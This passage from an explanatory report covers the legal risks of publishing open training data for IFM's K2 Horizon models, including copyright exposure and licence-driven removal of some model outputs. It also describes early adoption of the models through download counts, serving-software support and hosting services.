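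The legal risk of publishing training data is harder to dismiss, because copyright holders can search the data for their own work. In 2023 a Danish rights group had Books3, a widely used collection of pirated books, taken offline. IFM limits this risk by publishing a large amount of model-written text and leaving many outside datasets with their original publishers. It also removed the outputs of Llama and Qwen2.5-72B from some of Nvidia's data, probably because those models' licences put conditions on training with their outputs.

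TxT360-v2 still carries some risk because it contains other people's web text, and its licence, like that of K2-65B's dataset, doesn't cover the rights to individual texts. Apertus's developers went further in one respect by honouring websites' requests not to be used for AI training, even for pages collected before the request. More generally, the law can punish developers for disclosing data that their closed competitors may be using too.

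### Who has used it?

Early use was modest, with KIberblick counting between 151 and 220 downloads per model on the day after the launch. Developers of serving software quickly supported K2 Horizon, and SGLang offers tested instructions for running each of the six models on a single server. Baseten, a commercial hosting company, added the smallest model, K2-Horizon-0.9B, to its catalogue. For the compressed versions, IFM at first had to supply its own copy of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, while it waited for the main project to accept its changes.

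All of these uses need only the weights and the software to run them, so an ordinary open-weight release would have allowed them too. The benefits of the data and checkpoints will take longer to appear. Researchers didn't have the full list until November, and training a model on a new corpus can take months. The Gaperon models, for example, came out the year after TxT360.
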